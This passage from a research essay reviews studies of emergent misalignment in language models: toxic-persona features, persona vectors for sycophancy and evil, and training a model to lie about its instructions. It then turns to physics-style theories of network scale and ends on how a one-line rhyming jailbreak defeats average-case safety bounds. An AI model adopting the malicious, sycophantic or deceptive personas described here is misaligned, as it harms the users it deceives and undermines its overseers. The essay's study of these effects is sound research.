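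They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts. From the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most, they selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly when used for steering. They named the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment.

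Wang and colleagues chose the features for their effect on misalignment, which guaranteed part of this success. But the selection did not require the strongest feature to respond to villains in ordinary text. The feature could also serve as an early warning, because its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

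Reversing the effect took little training. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The health advice result is hard to explain if the bad behaviours were all separate habits. However, the model retrained on secure code wrote less insecure code than the one retrained on health advice, so some of the coding habit was separate.

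Describing what changed takes more than a single variable for malice. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the features that decreased most during fine-tuning. One of them is most active where an assistant's reply begins, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. But many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when the researchers reduced them in the original model, whereas the toxic persona feature could both restore good behaviour and cause misalignment.

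*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

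Anthropic's persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, start from a named trait rather than a fine-tuned model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds one for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by subtracting averages as in representation engineering. It compares replies given under instructions that encourage the trait with replies given under instructions simply to be helpful. According to Marks and colleagues, adding such a vector induces the trait, and prompts, examples and fine-tuning can all raise or lower activity along it. The vector for "evil" breaks down into features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, so it may be closer to a combination of several variables than to a single one.

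Steering a model with a vector for a whole character can also change individual traits. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge achieved 68% of a purpose-built vector's reduction in measured sycophancy in one model and 98% in another. We would expect this if steering a model towards a character also steered it towards that character's traits. But many steering directions can produce the same change in behaviour, so the result doesn't establish that explanation.

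Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning needs such a structure. He ran replies from an open model with 14 billion weights back through it twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. From the differences he found four directions for each of four subjects, and these overlapped across subjects far more than random directions would. Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

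Nadaf acknowledges an important weakness in the experiment. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the behaviour may have failed to spread because the model had not learned it. The study also has a single author and covers only one model.

### Rival explanations

*Erosion of safety training.* *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to fine-tuning that degrades the alignment a model already had. This fits the weakening of the assistant features, but erosion can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, and it became broadly misaligned to a similar degree.

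*Collapse of the characters.* Fine-tuning might instead damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a test to distinguish this from a shift in the Assistant's character. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while training it to preserve how its personas answer questionnaires. If the Assistant still turned malicious, collapse would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

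Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had nearly the same direction for misalignment. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the similarity depends on the data. In one model, it was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code.

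Li and colleagues then removed directions from the model trained on bad medical advice. Without intervention, 4.5% of its answers were misaligned. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. This rules out a single direction shared by all such models, and also the simplest persona account, in which every harmful dataset moves a model along the same line from good to evil. The result could still fit a persona made up of several features.

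*Local generalisation.* Li and colleagues propose that training on bad examples mainly affects prompts that resemble those examples. Using the model before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 real user prompts lay from the average for the training data. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score its answers for "evilness". Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so prompts further from the training data tended to draw less malicious answers.

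This prediction is impressive because the distances were available before fine-tuning began, but it is probably less accurate for single prompts than the figure suggests. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation. The scores correlated at only 0.60 with human ratings.

*The same character by another route.* Developers can also make a model malicious by instructing it to be evil or by showing it examples of evil answers. If fine-tuning on insecure code merely switched the model to a generally evil persona, we might expect the same pattern in all three cases. Li and colleagues compared them in four models, always measuring distance from the insecure code:

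| How the model became malicious | Average correlation with distance | Range across models | Average evilness (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 | 27.7 |
| instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.66 to +0.69 | 49.9 |
| eight examples of evil answers | +0.43 | −0.01 to +0.77 | 17.5 |

Only fine-tuning gave a consistent pattern, so it is not equivalent to an instruction to be evil. A defender of the persona account could reply that the fine-tuned model adopts the malicious character mainly in situations that resemble its training. That is plausible, but it requires a second variable to determine when the character appears. Distance could be that variable, since it predicts how far the effects of training spread. The persona is still needed to predict what those effects will be.

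### What would count against a persona level

A persona is useful as a macro-variable if its traits vary together, so that observing some lets us predict others. Emergent misalignment only partly meets this condition. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets led to different mixtures of bad behaviour. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors. Steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. No single feature reproduced the behaviour of any fine-tuned model.

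Traits also combine irregularly. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) examined persona vectors in two open models and found that some pairs of traits interfered with each other, while the standard method could not extract vectors for other traits. It recommends thinking of traits as places on a map, where moving towards one changes the distance to others, rather than as settings that can be adjusted independently.

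A persona should also predict behaviour on new tasks. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered models towards traits such as forgiveness and then had them play strategic games. The models' wording sometimes diverged from their choices, so a model could sound forgiving without playing that way. A persona that covers only tone is still a pattern, but it is less useful for predicting what a model will do.

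The most direct evidence against closure is that behaviour can depend on details that have nothing to do with character. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight original questions and tried 200 such endings. Depending on the model, the evilness scores for a question varied by 52 to 74 points on average. A direction fitted to the activations partly predicted these changes, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 in three models. The activations therefore contained information about behaviour that neither the question's meaning nor the persona supplied. The format of the training data also mattered, since misalignment was about half as common when the same content was written as code rather than as requests for advice.

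The control that best supports the persona account has also failed to replicate in one case. When Nadaf fine-tuned his model on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned. With the educational version, 4.5% to 8.0% were, the reverse of what the persona account predicts. A more sensitive measure, based on the first step of training, did show a small difference in the expected direction. The effect of intent may be too weak to detect in a model of this size, but the original result needs more replications before it can strongly support the persona account.

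Marks and colleagues discuss similar difficulties, such as meaningless strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. They suggest that these strings exploit bugs in how the model simulates the Assistant, much as an author might write a character badly. This may be right, but if any failed prediction can count as a bug, no behaviour could refute the account, so its defenders need to specify in advance which inputs they expect to disrupt the simulation.

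They also describe a case in which two persona accounts predict the same reply. Suppose developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might simulate a well-informed character who lies, or switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The first account implies that the model has learned to deceive, but in the second the character isn't lying. Researchers might be able to tell the two apart by asking about other events of 2024, or by searching the activations for the answer the model denies knowing.

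Even a complete description of the Assistant might not explain all of the network's behaviour. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. The model continued the user's message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same network typically gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences may have affected text written in another voice, or the network may have preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues say the evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

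### The charge of anthropomorphism

Li and colleagues object that explaining emergent misalignment as the acquisition of an evil persona treats a program like a person and leaves the mechanism unclear. Kelly similarly objects that cognitive descriptions in general characterise the whole system without grounding the description in a mechanism. He also cites the opposite error, the "deflationary fallacy" of assuming that if a system has a lower-level description, no other description of it can be correct.

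Marks and colleagues reply that they attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, a character, and not to the network that simulates it. Readers do the same when they discuss what a character in a novel wants. The distinction also accounts for some odd behaviour, such as Claude referring to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. It presumably does this because most characters in its training data are human. Modelling the Assistant as a human can be useful even though the program has no ancestors.

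Dennett's criterion is whether a description predicts behaviour efficiently. This is a good answer to the complaint that words like "malicious" are improper for a machine, but it doesn't show that a persona causes the behaviour. The criterion also only helps if people make their predictions before they see the results, because people are very good at finding a motive for something that has already happened. The persona account also has to predict behaviour better than other coarse descriptions do. A capable, well-meaning assistant should count 29 letters about as well as 30, but the analysis of the training task correctly predicted a difference.

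Marks and colleagues do make a prediction that researchers could test in this way. Developers who want a model to keep its instructions secret could train it to claim that it doesn't know them, or to say that it can't reveal them. Marks and colleagues expect the first option to make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, because a character who makes such false claims is dishonest. If training mainly affects similar prompts, as Li and colleagues argue, the extra dishonesty should be concentrated in answers to questions about confidential information and be rarer on less similar prompts. Researchers could train both versions and compare how often each lies about unrelated subjects.

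## Physical theories of scale applied to networks

Researchers who describe a network by a persona or an algorithm propose the description and then test it. Physicists can sometimes derive a coarse theory from a fine one using renormalisation, a procedure that also shows which fine details still matter at the coarse level. Several groups hope to do something similar for neural networks.

### One step on a grid of spins

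A simple model of a magnet is a grid of spins, each of which points up (+1) or down (−1). Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, divide a renormalisation step into coarse-graining and rescaling. On a 9 × 9 grid, a step could go like this:

1. Group the 81 spins into nine blocks of 3 × 3.
2. Average the spins in each block. Five up and four down give an average of 1/9.
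3. Rescale, by replacing each average with +1 or −1 according to its sign and counting distances in blocks instead of spins.

The result is a 3 × 3 grid of the same form as the original, so we can compare the two and repeat the step.

Suppose the spins are independent and a magnetic field makes each one point up with probability 0.6. A block points up if at least five of its nine spins do, which happens with probability 0.73. Suppose instead that the spins tend towards a chessboard pattern, pointing up with probability 0.6 on black squares and 0.4 on white ones. Each block contains five squares of one colour and four of the other, so the biases nearly cancel out.

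| Preference | Probability of up, original grid | After one step | After two steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, every square | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Alternating, black squares | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

A quantity is relevant if it grows when we repeat the step, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it stays about the same. Here the uniform preference is relevant and the alternating one is irrelevant. An effective theory describes the material at a given scale, using the blocks as variables and values of the relevant quantities specific to that scale. Materials that differ only in irrelevant quantities end up with the same effective theory, which physicists call universality.

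Relevance depends on how we group the spins and what we want to measure. In some magnets, neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. A physicist studying such a magnet would want to keep the alternating pattern, but averaging over blocks would erase it.

Real spins also influence their neighbours. In a single row with no magnetic field, we can remove every second spin and work out exactly how the rest interact. If neighbouring spins have a correlation of 0.8, the new neighbours have a correlation of 0.8², or 0.64, and repeating the step gives 0.64², or about 0.41. Greenspan and colleagues note that on a two-dimensional grid, removing spins this way creates interactions between distant spins. Physicists can drop these interactions to get a simple theory, but it is no longer exact.

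### Scale without space

Blocks are a natural choice in a magnet because spins mostly affect their neighbours. The order of the neurons in a layer has no such meaning, so something else has to play the part of scale. Greenspan and colleagues suggest several candidates:

- the noise level in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages, from the overall composition down to textures and edges;
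- the length of a stretch of text, since topic and speaker change slowly while grammar changes from word to word;
- the modes of a kernel, a function that measures how similarly a network treats two inputs;
- the number of features in a sparse autoencoder, where a "scientist" feature in a small one may split into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger one.

The noise level is a property of the model, whereas the researcher chooses the size of the autoencoder. Greenspan and colleagues think a good tool should stop resolving detail at about the point where the network does. They suspect that the most natural scale combines several that researchers can already track, though they don't expect there to be a single correct one.

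The theory of kernels is the most developed of these theories. In very wide networks with suitable starting weights, the kernel barely changes during training, and each mode's error shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where λ is the mode's eigenvalue, η the learning rate and t the training time. By the time a mode with eigenvalue 1 has lost 99% of its error, a mode with eigenvalue 0.01 has lost only about 5%. We can therefore drop modes with small eigenvalues and still describe most of what the network has learned. But such a network learns no new representations, and interpretability researchers mostly want to explain the representations that networks learn.

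Greenspan and colleagues propose building a toy model of renormalisation and a general tool that describes a real model at an adjustable resolution. The toy model would show how features combine across scales, and would probably be trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy. They cite as precedent a 2022 toy model of how networks store more features than they have dimensions, which led to sparse autoencoders in under a year.

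They also list what could have gone wrong if discarding small-scale components changes the behaviour under study. The researcher may have chosen the wrong scale, the wrong cutoff or the wrong notion of relevance. A feature may also be "dangerously irrelevant", meaning that it shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behaviour. The list is useful for improving a particular scheme. But because any of these problems could explain a failure, no single failure would count for much against the general idea that networks have natural scales.

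### Bounding what the description leaves out

The property that Greenspan and colleagues most want is separation of scales. Let X be a behaviour we can measure, z the variables that the coarse description keeps, and u everything it discards. Separation of scales then means that

|X(z, u) − X(z, u′)| ≤ ε for all permitted u and u′.

If ε is zero, the discarded detail makes no difference once z is fixed, as in Woodward's conditional irrelevance. If ε is positive, the discarded detail can still make some difference (a leak), but ε limits the leak in every case. The average leak, which is used to measure closure, limits only the typical leak.

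Discarding whatever varies least does not guarantee this. Suppose X = z + 50u, and on ordinary texts z varies by about 1 and u by about 0.01. Then u accounts for only about a ten-thousandth of their combined variance, but it typically shifts X by 0.5. If an unusual prompt pushes u to 0.2, X shifts by 10. A bound therefore has to limit both how strongly u affects X and how far any input can move u. Variance was also a poor indicator of importance in the J-space experiments.

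Physicists can prove separation of scales in some idealised theories and support it by experiment in others. For networks, Greenspan and colleagues expect the first proofs to be for toy models and under restricted conditions. They think a probabilistic bound is achievable, though they would prefer a strict one. A faithfulness test on a real model could support such a bound but not prove it.

Most of this is still a research programme. There are results for very wide networks, networks at the start of training, and small transformers trained on processes with known hidden states. But natural scales for language models have yet to be found, and the paper gives the form of the bound without deriving one for a language model.

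### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a broader physical theory, which they call learning mechanics, is already emerging. It would predict aggregate properties of training and of the trained network. One such property is sharpness, the curvature of the training loss in its most curved direction. When a network trains by gradient descent with step size η, its sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η (200 for a step size of 0.01) and stay there.

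The limit comes from overshooting the minimum. In a direction where the loss is ½sx², each step changes x to (1 − ηs)x, so if the sharpness s is greater than 2/η, each step lands farther from the minimum than the last. In a real network the loss is not exactly quadratic, and the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again.

This law predicts a property of training, but it doesn't explain why a trained model answers "Austin". Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They consider learning mechanics too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. Even a very coarse variable like sharpness, which compresses millions of weights into one number, can have nothing to do with what the model's output means.

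Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics and interpretability to help each other. Interpretability researchers often assume that features are directions in the activations, that circuits occupy particular components, that few features matter on any one input, and that complex computations combine simpler ones. A theory of training could explain when and why these assumptions hold. In return, interpretability provides phenomena for the theory to explain, such as the wave-like features that networks learn for some algebraic tasks. But they list a formal definition of "feature" among the open problems, so learning mechanics cannot yet define the units that interpretability needs.

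### A shared path through training

Simon and colleagues also cite similarities between networks trained in different ways, though they caution that the degree of similarity depends on the measure used. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared whole training runs. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, using 2,296 configurations that varied in architecture, size, training method and starting weights. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave them 151,407 models.

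They described each model by the probabilities it assigned to the ten classes for every training image, which takes 450,000 numbers. For two models that assign probabilities p_c and q_c to class c, the distance on one image is

−log Σ_c √(p_c q_c),

and they averaged this over the images. They then looked for a space with few dimensions that preserved the distances between models. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure and fifty captured 98%. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, a larger image collection, the figures for 792 models were 84% and 96%.

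Some similarity is inevitable, because most networks start near random guessing and end near the correct labels. But the networks did not take the shortest route between these points, and those that had first learned random labels soon joined the common path. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, a 2025 follow-up, argues from exactly solvable linear models that the task causes the low dimensionality. If so, the path may reveal more about the images than about the networks' mechanisms.

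A model's position on the path shows roughly how far its training has progressed, but not how it recognises a particular picture. Networks on the path also differ in how well they generalise. The median error on new images was 9.6% for large residual networks and 39.7% for fully connected ones.

*Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) similarly reports that the training paths of small transformers that learned modular arithmetic collapsed onto three or four dimensions. It links these dimensions more directly to the computation and reports that sparse autoencoders did not isolate the computation. This is a reason to look beyond single features, but results from such a small task are weak evidence about language models.

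### The paths of tokens through the layers

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, studied trained models instead. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and followed the last token of each through the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium. The paths formed a bundle around a common average, which they approximated by

x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ(t,τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t,τ).

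Here x(t) is the token's activations after layer t. The equation expresses them in the main directions of the bundle at that layer, stretches each coordinate by Λ, rotates the result into the main directions τ layers later, and adds random noise w. The noise variance grows by about 20% per layer. Simulated paths had nearly the same distribution as the real ones.

The equation is less compact than it looks. The noise has only two parameters, but a general rotation in 1,024 dimensions takes 523,776 numbers to specify, and the main directions change from layer to layer.

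GPT-2's layers also involve no chance, because the text completely determines the activations. The noise stands for whatever the linear approximation leaves out. The equation describes the average behaviour of many texts. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a text lies in how its path differs from the average, so explaining the next word after one particular text would require much of what the equation treats as noise.

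Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the computation on a given input. After each layer, they kept only the directions in which the texts varied most, then compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the model's original ones. When they kept 256 of the 1,024 dimensions, the average difference was about a tenth of the difference between unrelated texts. The other dimensions therefore mattered little for typical passages of *Walden*. But 256 directions that rotate between layers are not yet a readable explanation, and the average doesn't show how large the difference was for the worst passage.

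The controls partly support the finding. The equation failed for GPT-2 with random weights, so training produced the pattern. Random strings of tokens followed a path close to that of real text, which suggests that much of the shared path has little to do with meaning, although a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. The pattern also appeared in Llama 2, Mistral and two Llama 3.2 models, except in the last layer of Mistral and the Llama 3.2 models.

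Later studies differ on what counts as low-dimensional. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025), 40 dimensions captured about half the variance in how activations changed from sentence to sentence. The paper calls this a practical approximation and does not claim that the process stays within those dimensions. Those 40 dimensions would not meet the threshold of 85% of the variance used in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025). *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that reasoning paths collapse onto few dimensions in every model tested.

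Some newer work relates the paths to particular inputs. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, found that the paths of prompts with related meanings converged in the middle and late layers. This convergence connects geometry with meaning, but does not by itself show that the model uses the geometry to choose its answer. *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out that attention can amplify small disturbances while a model generates text. In renormalisation, a disturbance that grows is called "relevant", however small it is at first.

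### One harmful prompt

*Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay posted in August 2025, cites the shared training path and the token paths as evidence for universal principles in AI models. One commenter objected that a one-sentence rhyme can jailbreak a model, getting it to ignore its safety training. An account that averages millions of parameters into one macro-variable would not capture this effect. The author replied that work on features and circuits is still useful and that the physical approach deserves more recognition, which does not answer the objection.

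The objection holds for averages over many texts, because a single rhyme barely changes them. It is weaker for a macro-variable that we can measure on one prompt, such as the activity of a persona feature, unless the rhyme works through details that the variable leaves out.

The grid of spins shows how someone can exploit such details. The one spin left after two steps points up if at least five of the nine blocks do, and a block points up if at least five of its nine spins do. Twenty-five carefully placed up spins can therefore make the last spin point up even if the other 56 point down. If each spin instead pointed up at random with probability 25/81, the last spin would point up only about 0.1% of the time. The average-case prediction, though accurate for random arrangements, fails when someone chooses the arrangement this way.

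Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics favours accurate average-case predictions over worst-case bounds, so it is not designed to answer this objection. The bound that Greenspan and colleagues propose would answer part of it. If the bound held for every input, no arrangement of the discarded details, however improbable, could change X by more than ε. A probabilistic bound would leave exceptions that an attacker could look for. Greenspan and colleagues also mention Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's work on estimating the probability of rare outputs, but an estimate for randomly drawn inputs has the same weakness.

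Even a strict bound limits only the effect of the discarded details, and a prompt can also change z, the variables that the description keeps. Suppose X is a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, scores above 0.5 are unacceptable, and the bound ε is 0.1. Researchers would still have to show that the coarse description predicts a score of at most 0.4 for every z that a prompt can produce. That is feasible if z has few possible values or a simple structure, but Greenspan and colleagues warn that a network's effective description may itself be high-dimensional.
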